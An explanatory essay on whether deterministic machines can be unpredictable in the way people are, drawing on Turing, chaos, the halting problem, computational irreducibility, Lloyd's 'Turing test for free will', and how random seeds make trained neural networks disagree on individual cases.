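# Can deterministic machines be unpredictable in the way people are?

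## What do "deterministic" and "unpredictable" mean here?

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same result. Engineers build digital computers to have this property, and nearly everything people do with computers relies on it. A spreadsheet, for example, should show the same total each time someone opens it, unless the data has changed. People do not seem to work this way. Someone who sees the same menu on two evenings may order different meals, and perhaps neither they nor the waiter could have predicted the choices. Calì notes in *Free will and algorithms* that people commonly distinguish humans from machines in this way, treating humans as unpredictable and machines as regular. Whether the distinction holds depends a good deal on what "deterministic" and "unpredictable" mean.

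### Turing's version of the problem

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951 as the third of five BBC radio talks on computing (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a suitably programmed computer could deserve to be called a brain. But he acknowledged that behaving like a brain "seems to involve free will", while the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined" (Turing, 1951).

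Turing saw two ways to resolve this. Perhaps the feeling of free will is an illusion, in which case the machine lacks nothing that people have. Or people may have free will without their behaviour showing it, in which case even a perfect imitation would be "a mere sham". Turing admitted that he did not know how to decide between these. Either way, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, and he suggested two ways to achieve this. The designer could make its behaviour depend on "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium", whose outcomes nobody knows how to predict. Or the designer could build a machine without such a device that still looks random to anyone who does not know the details of its construction. The second method is more surprising, because such a machine is as determined as an adding machine and appears free only because the onlooker does not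 know how it works.

Turing was also answering Ada Lovelace, who described Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in the 1840s. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Jones recounts that the first three speakers in the BBC series each judged this claim differently. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, accepted it. Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, was of two minds. He compared a computer "obeying" an instruction to a train obeying the points, which goes to Crewe if they lie one way and to Macclesfield if they lie the other. But he also said that fairly short programs can lead to operations so tangled that even the programmer cannot predict their course. Jones observes that the railway comparison hides this unpredictability, since anyone who can see the points knows where the train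 will end up.

Turing went furthest. He granted that a machine can only do what people order it to do, and that anything else would be "a mechanical fault", but he denied that they must know the consequences of their orders. If a program led to something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to credit the machine with originating it.

### How noisy parts make a repeatable machine

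Turing could call the computer completely determined because he was thinking of its logic. The physical hardware is subject to heat and stray voltages, so it is not obvious that the machine should repeat itself exactly.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a text for engineering undergraduates, starts with a design that fails. In this design, a voltage represents the brightness of a point in a picture, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. A circuit block that should copy the voltage will in practice add a small error. The next block can't correct the error, because the wrong voltage is a valid voltage for a slightly different picture. It passes the error on and adds its own, so the picture gets blurrier with every block in the chain.

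Digital circuits avoid this by using only two values, 0 and 1, and by setting stricter voltage limits for outputs than for inputs. In the course's worked example, an inverter (a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) must output 0.5 volts or less for a 0 and 3.5 volts or more for a 1, but it accepts any input up to 1 volt as a 0 and any input from 3 volts up as a 1. Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and interference adds another 0.4 volts. The next inverter receives 0.8 volts, which still counts as a 0, and outputs a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, so the interference isn't passed on. Engineers call the half-volt difference between the output and input limits the noise margin. They call the range between 1 and 3 volts the forbidden zone, and the designer guarantees nothing about the output when an input falls in it.

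Two inputs 2 volts apart (1 and 3) must produce outputs at least 3 volts apart (3.5 and 0.5), so somewhere in the forbidden zone the output has to change faster than the input. Resistors and capacitors can't do this by themselves, so gates use transistors, which let a small voltage control a larger one from the power supply. As a result, every gate restores the signal as well as processing it.

A designer can then describe a gate completely with a table that gives the output for each combination of inputs. A gate with three inputs needs eight rows. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that such a table can also describe any number of these gates wired together without loops. Circuits with memory also have a stored state, which together with the inputs determines what happens next. These circuits are deterministic as defined above, and engineers make them so by suppressing what the material would otherwise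 do.

They almost always achieve it. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss and that silently corrupt results. The program finishes normally, but the answer is wrong. When they tested processors already known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or roughly one every seven weeks for each chip. A faulty chip's voltage, temperature and internal state vary from run to run, so the same program can go wrong on one run and not on another, which makes the chip nondeterministic from the programmer's point of view.

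Radiation can exceed the noise margins of healthy hardware too. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that a JetBlue airliner flying from Cancun to Newark on 30 October 2025 suddenly pitched downwards without any input from the pilots. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls of its A320 family need, and about 6,000 jets potentially required a fix. A working paper at ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, classes the fault as a possible "single event upset", in which radiation alters data held in a circuit. Cases like these are examples of Turing's mechanical faults, and they are far too rare to explain why anyone would find a computer's ordinary behaviour hard to foresee.

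### Determined does not mean foreseeable

Determinism is a property of a system alone, whereas predictability also depends on who or what is predicting the system, and on that predictor's stated knowledge and computing power. The same system can therefore be unpredictable to one predictor and predictable to another.

A small example makes this concrete. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic procedure whose output looks random to anyone who does not know its starting value, which programmers call the seed. Programs use such generators wherever they need something like dice. One simple type, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Take the rule "x becomes (5x + 3) mod 16", where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16, and let the seed be 1:

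- 5 × 1 + 3 = 8, which is below 16, so the next number is 8
- 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which is 2 × 16 + 11, so the next is 11
- 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which is 3 × 16 + 10, so the next is 10
- 5 × 10 + 3 = 53, which is 3 × 16 + 5, so the next is 5

The full sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, after which it returns to 1 and repeats. Each round visits every number from 0 to 15 exactly once. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for a full round, which go back to a theorem of Hull and Dobell. The added constant and the divisor must share no factor greater than 1, which is true of 3 and 16. The multiplier minus one must also be divisible by every prime factor of the divisor, and by 4 if the divisor is. Here the multiplier minus one is 4, which is divisible by both 2, the only prime factor of 16, and 4.

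Someone who knows only that the numbers lie between 0 and 15 has, at the start, a one in sixteen chance of guessing the next. Someone who knows the rule and the seed can predict every number, and will get the same sequence again tomorrow on another computer. Many predictors fall between these two. One who notices that odd and even numbers alternate improves the chance to one in eight. One who knows the type of rule and the divisor needs only the first three numbers, 1, 8 and 11. The step from 1 to 8 is 7 and the step from 8 to 11 is 3, so the multiplier times 7 must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. Among the numbers from 0 to 15, only 5 does that (35 = 2 × 16 + 3). The multiplier then gives the added constant, and with both, this person can predict the rest of the sequence.

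The generators in real software use far larger numbers, but the same point applies. Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the numbers as an onlooker would. With the divisor fixed, the networks learned to continue sequences whose multiplier and added constant had not appeared in training, for divisors as large as 2³², about 4.3 billion. They used a pattern that also appears in the toy example. When the divisor is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers alternates, the digit before it repeats every four steps, the one before that every eight, and so on. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) then tested a widely used family of generators that shift, rotate and cut off digits to hide such regularities. Transformers predicted these as well, even when given only a single bit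 of each number. This shows that whether a sequence looks random depends on the observer, but it doesn't prove that a neural network can predict the generators on an ordinary computer, because the divisors tested went up to only 2²², about four million, which is small by the standards of serious use.

Conversely, a stochastic system can be very predictable. A system is stochastic when probabilities describe it, because its outcome depends on a random or pseudo-random draw. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives radioactive decay as an example in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Nobody can tell when a single nucleus will decay, but given many nuclei, a physicist can predict almost perfectly what fraction will have decayed by a certain time.

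Aaronson also explains why determinism alone is a weak idea to argue about. A believer can say that everything is written in an encyclopedia that only God reads. A secular thinker can say that the present state of the universe determines the future, and add hidden variables to that state whenever known physics doesn't include enough to do so. No observation could refute either claim, and neither helps anyone predict anything. A better question is what a particular predictor could work out, because that can be answered. Aaronson considers an extreme predictor, which can use any technology that the laws of physics permit as long as it does not destroy the system it studies. A user who sees only a program's output is a much weaker predictor, and an engineer who has the code and the seed is somewhere in between.

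### Four ways a predictor can fail

Sometimes the predictor knows only the probability of each outcome. Someone throwing a fair die can't tell which face will come up, but knows that each has a one in six chance and that a thousand throws will produce about 167 sixes. Physicists would add that a die is large enough to obey ordinary mechanics, so a good enough measurement of the throw might reduce the uncertainty. Turing made the same reservation about his roulette wheel.

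A different kind of unpredictability comes from not knowing the rule or the state. The top card of a shuffled deck is fixed before anyone turns it over, but a player can't name it without peeking. Turing's machine with the hidden design and the small generator above are unpredictable for the same reason, and someone who had the missing information could predict them.

Information does not always help, though. In the children's card game beggar-my-neighbour, the players make no choices, and the rules determine every move once the cards are dealt. Yet even someone who has seen both hands has no known way to tell who will win except to play the game through or simulate it. The strict form of this obstacle is computational irreducibility, which means that no method finds a process's outcome faster than running the process. Newman's programmer, baffled by a program he wrote himself, is in this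 position or close to it, since failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. A faster computer still helps if it can run the steps faster than the process itself does.

The last kind is Knightian unpredictability, named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Something is unpredictable in this sense when nobody can give even reliable probabilities for it. An example is what work a child born today will be doing at forty. Some of the jobs do not exist yet, and two sensible people could give very different odds without either being able to correct the other. Aaronson uses a faulty program to show how this differs from ordinary chance. If the program fails only when its random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely that will happen and may decide to live with it. If it fails only when a user types 3456, the programmer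 cannot calculate the odds, since that may be the one number the user cares about.

One event can fall under several of these headings, depending on the predictor. The toy generator's next output is like the throw of a sixteen-sided die to someone who knows only the range. Someone who has the rule but not the seed is just missing information, and can predict the next output once they see the current number. So anyone who claims that people are unpredictable and computers are not, or the reverse, has to specify which kind of unpredictability they mean and for which predictor.

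### Unpredictability is not free will

Turing moved in a few sentences from free will to machines that appear random, but appearing random is different from having free will. Calì shows this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Suppose its programmers tell it to play one random move after every twelve calculated ones. Nobody can foresee the thirteenth move, but it is no freer than the other twelve, because a random criterion has only replaced the calculation that settled them. An action can also be both predictable and free. If a woman has never broken a promise, it is easy to predict that she will keep her next one, but few people would conclude that she does not keep it freely.

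Many philosophers think freedom does not require unpredictability. Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if it was determined, and Calì quotes the philosopher Ted Honderich as saying that determinism leaves the question of freedom "pretty well untouched". Aaronson partly disagrees, since he thinks Knightian unpredictability is necessary for free will, but he does not equate the two. In his account, "free will" combines two ideas, that nothing outside constrains the choice and that the choice is really one's own. A sceptic could deny the second whatever the facts were, and Aaronson sees no observation that would settle the dispute.

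People can measure how well a given predictor foresees what a person or a machine will do. Whether deterministic machines can be unpredictable in the way people are is mainly a question about this measurable kind of predictability, and much of it has an answer whichever of Turing's two ways out is right.

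## Can a machine that follows fixed rules be unpredictable at all?

In his radio talk, Turing claimed that a fully determined machine could look random to an onlooker. He had defended a similar claim the year before in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. There he considered the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He might assume that two voltages were equal, for example, and forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

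He thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to miss this because they imagine that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. But working out the consequences takes work, even for someone who knows every rule that a machine follows.

### Rules that nobody can work out from outside

Another objection in the 1950 paper is that nobody could write down rules for what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear at once. The conclusion is that people do not follow rules, and so are not machines.

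Turing agreed that nobody could write the rule book. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which apply to a person's body whether or not anyone knows them. People may obey laws of behaviour even if they have no rule book for their conduct. No observer could ever search long enough to conclude that such laws don't exist.

Turing illustrated how little a failed search proves with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. It took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not yet tried. A rough calculation supports him. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers. An observer who entered one every two seconds for a thousand years, the time Turing thought reasonable,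 would try about 16 billion, or fewer than two in every million. To predict the replies to the rest, the observer would have to guess the program. Turing also pointed out that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it has a random element, since a program can get a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of pi.

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. A lever in a closed box determines which it does. One cog moves the lever on every go, and a slower one also moves it on every seventh go, so the automaton drinks on every second go and every seventh, except multiples of fourteen. An onlooker who sees it drink on goes 2, 4 and 6 will probably expect it to leave the tea on go 7, and will be wrong. If they dismiss that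 as a fluke and still expect it to drink on every even go, they will be wrong again on go 14.

Two cogs are enough to make the box this hard to predict. Hadley calculates that with ten cogs and ten gear ratios, it would have ten billion internal states. A cog that moved the lever only once in 999,983 turns would make the automaton look almost spontaneous. But he adds that the unpredictability "comes from ignorance", because an engineer who knows both the design and the present position of the cogs can predict every go.

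Turing's program and Hadley's box are unpredictable only to people who can't inspect them. Chaos, the halting problem and computational irreducibility make prediction difficult even for someone who knows the rules.

### Chaos

Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply the rule "x becomes 4x(1 − x)" again and again. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3, but the predictor measures it as 0.301:

| Step | From 0.3 | From 0.301 |
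|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 |

The prediction is good for about five steps and useless by the eighth. The gap shrinks on some steps and grows on others, but on average it doubles with each step. This happens because any number x between 0 and 1 can be written as sin²θ for some angle θ, and 4x(1 − x) then equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, along with any error in it.

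Measuring the starting value more precisely helps little. If two starting values differ by only 10⁻¹⁵, the gap fills the whole range after about 50 steps, because it doubles at each step and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A measurement a thousand times more precise gains only ten more steps. Mathematicians call this rapid growth of small errors in a deterministic system "chaos."

Unpredictable systems that follow fixed rules are common in nature. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each of roughly 10²⁵ molecules follows a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Turing's example was that moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche killed a man a year later.

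But Turing argued that digital computers are different, because slight physical errors do not build up from step to step. The restoring gates described earlier prevent this. The numbers stored in a computer can still behave chaotically. Changing the last stored digit of x makes the sequence look completely different after about 50 steps. But if the same program starts again from the same stored number, it will produce exactly the same sequence. Rounding makes the sequence drift away from the one that exact arithmetic would give, but it drifts in the same way on every run. Chaos is therefore a problem only when the starting state has to be measured rather than copied.

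### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Programmers would like a checker that could always tell which, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no such program can exist. The proof supposes that there is one and uses it to build a program that it gets wrong:

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever".
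2. Use H to build a program D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so there can be no such H.

H can read the full text of the program and run for as long as necessary, so neither secrecy nor measurement error plays any part here. The same obstacle appears in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other live cell dies. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, notes that no general method can determine, for every starting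 pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

The proof rules out a general method that works for every program, but it can still be possible to predict a particular program correctly. Any proposed checker fails on some program, but another checker may handle that program correctly. Many cases are also easy. A program that prints one word and stops will stop, and the Game of Life pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps as long as nothing is in its way.

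Some people took results like this to show that human minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds are free of such limits. He also wrote that a person who finds a question one machine must get wrong has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that runs without further input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. In principle, someone could wait and see which. But Turing estimated that the Manchester machine had about 1 followed by 50,000 zeros possible states, and its memory was tiny by modern standards.

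### Processes without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without calculating its position for every day in between. Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems allow no such shortcut, even when their rules are very simple. He called these systems computationally irreducible.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule turns a row of black and white cells into a new row. In the simplest kind, each new cell depends only on the old cell in that place and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which he numbered. Under Rule 254, a new cell is black if any of the three old cells was black. Starting from one black cell, this produces a solid black triangle, so anyone can describe the millionth row without drawing the ones before it.

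Under Rule 30, a new cell takes the colour of the old left neighbour, but reverses it if the old cell itself or its right neighbour was black. Here are the first five rows from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody has found a pattern in how it continues. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the first billion, about what a fair coin would give.

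Chaos and irreducibility are different problems. In the chaos example, the predictor did not know the exact starting value. With Rule 30, the predictor knows that the start is a single black cell but still seems to need to work through every row. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) has a shortcut. If the starting value is written as sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so the result after 1,000 steps is sin²(2¹⁰⁰⁰θ). Someone who knew the starting value to a little over 300 decimal places could calculate this result without working through the 999 steps in between.

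No one has proved whether Rule 30 has a shortcut. One of Wolfram's prize problems asks whether finding the nth cell of the middle column requires effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes effort proportional to n², so a much faster method could exist. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) offers a new way to represent the pattern but proves no minimum effort. Mathematicians do not even know whether the column eventually repeats. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column cannot settle permanently on one colour, but does not rule out other repeating patterns.

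Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) defined the idea precisely in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state has to compute all the earlier states, or intermediate results from which those states can be computed quickly. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of such a process faster than the best step-by-step simulation. But Zwirn later acknowledged that nobody has proved that any process meets the definition. The evidence that particular systems are irreducible is that people have looked for shortcuts and not found them.

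Even if a process is irreducible in its details, some of its features may be easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of various automata into larger blocks and tracked only the blocks. Some automata that seemed irreducible cell by cell followed simple, predictable rules at this scale. Similarly, nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but the room's temperature is easy to forecast. Predicting whether a friend will come to dinner does not require knowing what each of the friend's nerve cells will do.

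Wolfram thinks that irreducibility explains why people seem free. The cells of an automaton follow definite rules and have no freedom, and he suggests that the same is probably largely true of the nerve cells in a brain. But working out the behaviour from the rules takes so much computation that nobody can foresee it just by looking at the rules. Wolfram considers this "the basic origin of the apparent freedom" in both automata and living brains.

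The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the steps of human thought are computationally irreducible. Wolfram says only that he suspects this, though he has a broader reason to expect it in his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture about nature and not a theorem. Under this principle, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other, so a brain or a computer has no advantage over the systems it tries to predict. The second assumption is that people call behaviour free mainly when they cannot predict it. This is doubtful, since the woman in Calì's example, who always keeps her promises, seems both predictable and free.

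### Telling a machine what it will do

A machine with a red lamp and a green lamp can be built so that when someone types in a prediction of which lamp will light up, it lights the other one. This takes only a single inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, and nothing about the machine is random. Even a predictor who knows its wiring perfectly and has unlimited computing power can't type in a correct prediction. The program D in the halting proof works in the same way, since it gets a prediction about itself from H and does the opposite.

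The predictor fails only because the prediction is one of the machine's inputs. If the predictor types "red" and writes "green" on paper that the machine never receives, the written prediction will be right every time. The predictor could also be right about a machine that ignored the prediction or complied with it.

People can do the same thing. A diner who hears that he is bound to order the fish can order the lamb to defy the prediction, and may take this as proof of his free will. Hadley bases his account of free will on this behaviour. He describes a deterministic agent that values independence and responds to challenges. If it also sets itself challenges, it builds up a record of being able to do otherwise. In his view a computer could in principle have this property, so defying a prediction is no evidence that a choice was undetermined.

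### Lloyd's deciders

A similar difficulty arises, even without an announcement, when a decider tries to foresee its own choice. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, defines a decider as anything that takes in what it needs to make a decision, processes it, and produces the decision. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer can in principle simulate those laws. Every decider then corresponds to a program, so Turing's proof implies that no general method can tell, for every decider and every yes-or-no problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. Lloyd stresses that this holds for completely deterministic deciders as well as for ones that use random guesses or quantum mechanics.

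Real deciders cannot think for ever, however. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment will have to fight. Lloyd therefore adds a time limit and counts silence as a "no". Every decision is now computable, since a predictor can run the decider until the time is up, and the question becomes how long prediction takes. His proof uses a method that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. Picture a table with a row for each decider that works within the limit and a column for each problem. The top corner might look like this:

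| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right reads yes, no, yes. Reversing it gives no, yes, no. A decider that gave these answers would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the table, so it can't be in any row. If a predictor could work out any entry within the time limit, someone could build a decider that uses the predictor to find the diagonal answer and reverses it, also within the limit. That decider would belong in the table, which is a contradiction. So any general method of prediction must sometimes take more steps than the deciders are allowed.

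Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot in general know her decision without going through the whole process of deciding, or another process at least as long. "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself," he writes. He thinks this is why most people feel that their choices are free, whether or not those choices are determined.

Lloyd's proof shows only that every general method is sometimes slow, which does not mean that any particular decider is hard to predict. Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did. His wife knew what he would order before he did, without simulating his brain.

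Lloyd's "Turing test for free will" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that can honestly answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and no way to model itself. Lloyd thinks the operating system of a computer or phone does much better. It decides which programs run, allocates memory to itself and to them, and has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. He does not claim it is conscious, and he says passing the test does not require consciousness.

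Anyone could build a trivial device that outputs "yes, yes, yes, no". Lloyd admits this but says the test isn't meant to convince other people, so a cheat would only be cheating itself. The test therefore can't show an outsider whether a machine has free will, or even whether it believes it does. Still, Lloyd's argument gives a reason to think that a deterministic machine could be as unable as a person to foresee its own decisions.

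### Running a copy ahead of the machine

A strong objection to all of this follows from a point Turing made in 1950. A digital computer with enough speed and storage can exactly imitate any other digital machine, given a complete description of it. So a predictor who has a copy of the program, its present state and its inputs can run the copy first to see what the original will do, even without understanding the program.

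This rules out the cases that depend on hidden workings. Someone with a copy of Turing's small program could get every reply in advance. Hadley acknowledges that exact replicas of his clockwork automaton, set up identically and given a coin at the same nanosecond, would all make the same decision. Chaos doesn't make a digital machine unpredictable to someone with an exact copy of its stored numbers either, because there is no initial error to grow.

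The halting problem prevents prediction only for questions about an unlimited future. A copy that runs a thousand times faster than the original can show in about nine hours what the original will do over the next year. If the copy has not stopped by then, the predictor still may not know whether it ever will. But people who want to predict a choice usually want to know what will happen by a particular time, and the copy is enough for that.

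If a process is irreducible, it remains so even when someone can run a copy of it, because running a copy is not a shortcut. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains that Wolfram's principle allows a faster simulation only if a faster computer performs every step. A predictor with a faster computer or an earlier start will therefore know the outcome in advance, but has to do about as much work as the process itself. Someone with the same hardware who starts at the same moment will learn the outcome no sooner than anyone else.

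Lloyd's result has the same limitation, since it is about the number of computational steps, not seconds. He imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain works and tells that person her decision before she has reached it. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring a decider's neural signals might predict her decision before she knows it herself. He argues that the decider has no general way to work out her decision in advance by her own reasoning.

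The copy doesn't help if the predictor has to announce the prediction to the lamp machine. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including the prediction. It lights the green lamp when the predictor tries "red" and the red lamp when the predictor tries "green", so the predictor learns only that there is no true prediction to announce.

The objection also assumes that the predictor already has the inputs, which is reasonable for a program that receives all its data at the start. But a program that talks to strangers receives new input with every message. The predictor's copy can run ahead only until it needs the next message, and then the predictor has to guess what the strangers will write. Aaronson's faulty program, for example, fails only when a user types 3456, so its owner can have a perfect copy and still not know when it will fail.

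Someone trying to predict a person faces this problem and a more basic one. An engineer can copy a program and its stored state, but nobody has ever made such a copy of a person. Whether anyone could depends on facts about brains and physics that these theorems don't cover.

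## Where does chance enter a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing fixed arithmetic with stored numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If a unit receives 2 and 3 and its weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and it passes 0.4 on to the next layer. In a language model, the input is a text and the output is a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

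The weights come from training. A program compares the network's output for some examples with the right answers, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The arithmetic is deterministic, but engineers add chance when they train the network, and usually again when the finished network writes text.

Turing had already combined random construction with training in 1948, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He described "unorganised machines", networks of simple logic gates wired together largely at random, and suggested that a human infant's cortex is a machine of this kind. He considered them about the simplest model of a nervous system with "a random arrangement of neurons" (quoted in Copeland and Proudfoot). Turing proposed to educate them with rewards and punishments. In one of his examples, the education continues until the machine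 is organised much like the ACE, a computer he had designed. Chance affects only the machine's initial wiring, because its gates follow fixed rules from then on.

### Chance in training

Modern networks start from random weights. If all the weights started equal, every unit in a layer would calculate the same thing and receive the same correction, so the units could never learn different jobs. Engineers also shuffle the training examples, and many use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

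All of these random choices normally come from pseudo-random number generators, so an engineer who changes the seeds gets a different network from the same design and data. Even a tiny difference at the start can lead to a different network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image-recognition network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with every other random choice held fixed. They then compared the trained networks by blending their weights in various proportions. If a blend performs much worse than either network, the two have reached different solutions.

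Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause this. The same change had much less effect when it came 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, had a measurable effect. This early sensitivity resembles the chaos described earlier, but Kwok and colleagues found that the gap between the two networks did not show the exponential growth seen in textbook cases.

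Repeating a training run with the same seeds should reproduce the same network, but in practice the match is not always exact. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system, a second run with the same seed and training file scored 0.5333 instead of 0.5343. Scores from runs with three different seeds for the training data had a standard deviation of 0.0054, about five times that gap. One repeat is not much evidence, but it suggests that the seed accounted for most of the variation between runs and the way the computer carried out the arithmetic accounted for a little.

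### Equal scores, different answers

Networks trained with different seeds often get almost the same overall score but disagree about particular cases. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks. In each group they varied one source of chance (the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout) and kept the other two fixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the networks were right about 86% of the time, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet on up to about half of the test images, at least two networks with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, such disagreements typically affected less than 20% of the test images.

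This measure gives a higher rate of disagreement than comparing two networks would, because an image counts if even one of as many as 100 networks gives a different answer. Two networks that are each right on 86% of the images must both be right on at least 72%, so they can disagree on at most 28%. The measure does show how many answers could have been different with another seed. Of the three sources of chance, the starting weights caused the most disagreement on tables of measurements, but the three differed much less on images.

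In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on ordinary images, gave each a new last layer with random starting weights, and trained them to classify medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design. In the main experiments, which involved 1,000 networks, statistical tests could not distinguish any network's accuracy from that of the best in its group, with two exceptions. But for some patients, the predicted diagnosis depended on the random seed. The share of cases on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

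"Indistinguishable" sometimes overstates how similar the networks are. The accuracy of one design on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16 percentage points, and a test on more images might have separated the good networks from the bad. Networks that are usually right can disagree on fewer cases, and Lockfisch and colleagues also found that disagreement fell when a larger network was more accurate but hardly changed when the extra size brought no gain in accuracy.

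Language models show a similar pattern. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs of the same size, apart from two runs at the largest size that had trained badly. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on about five questions in eight.

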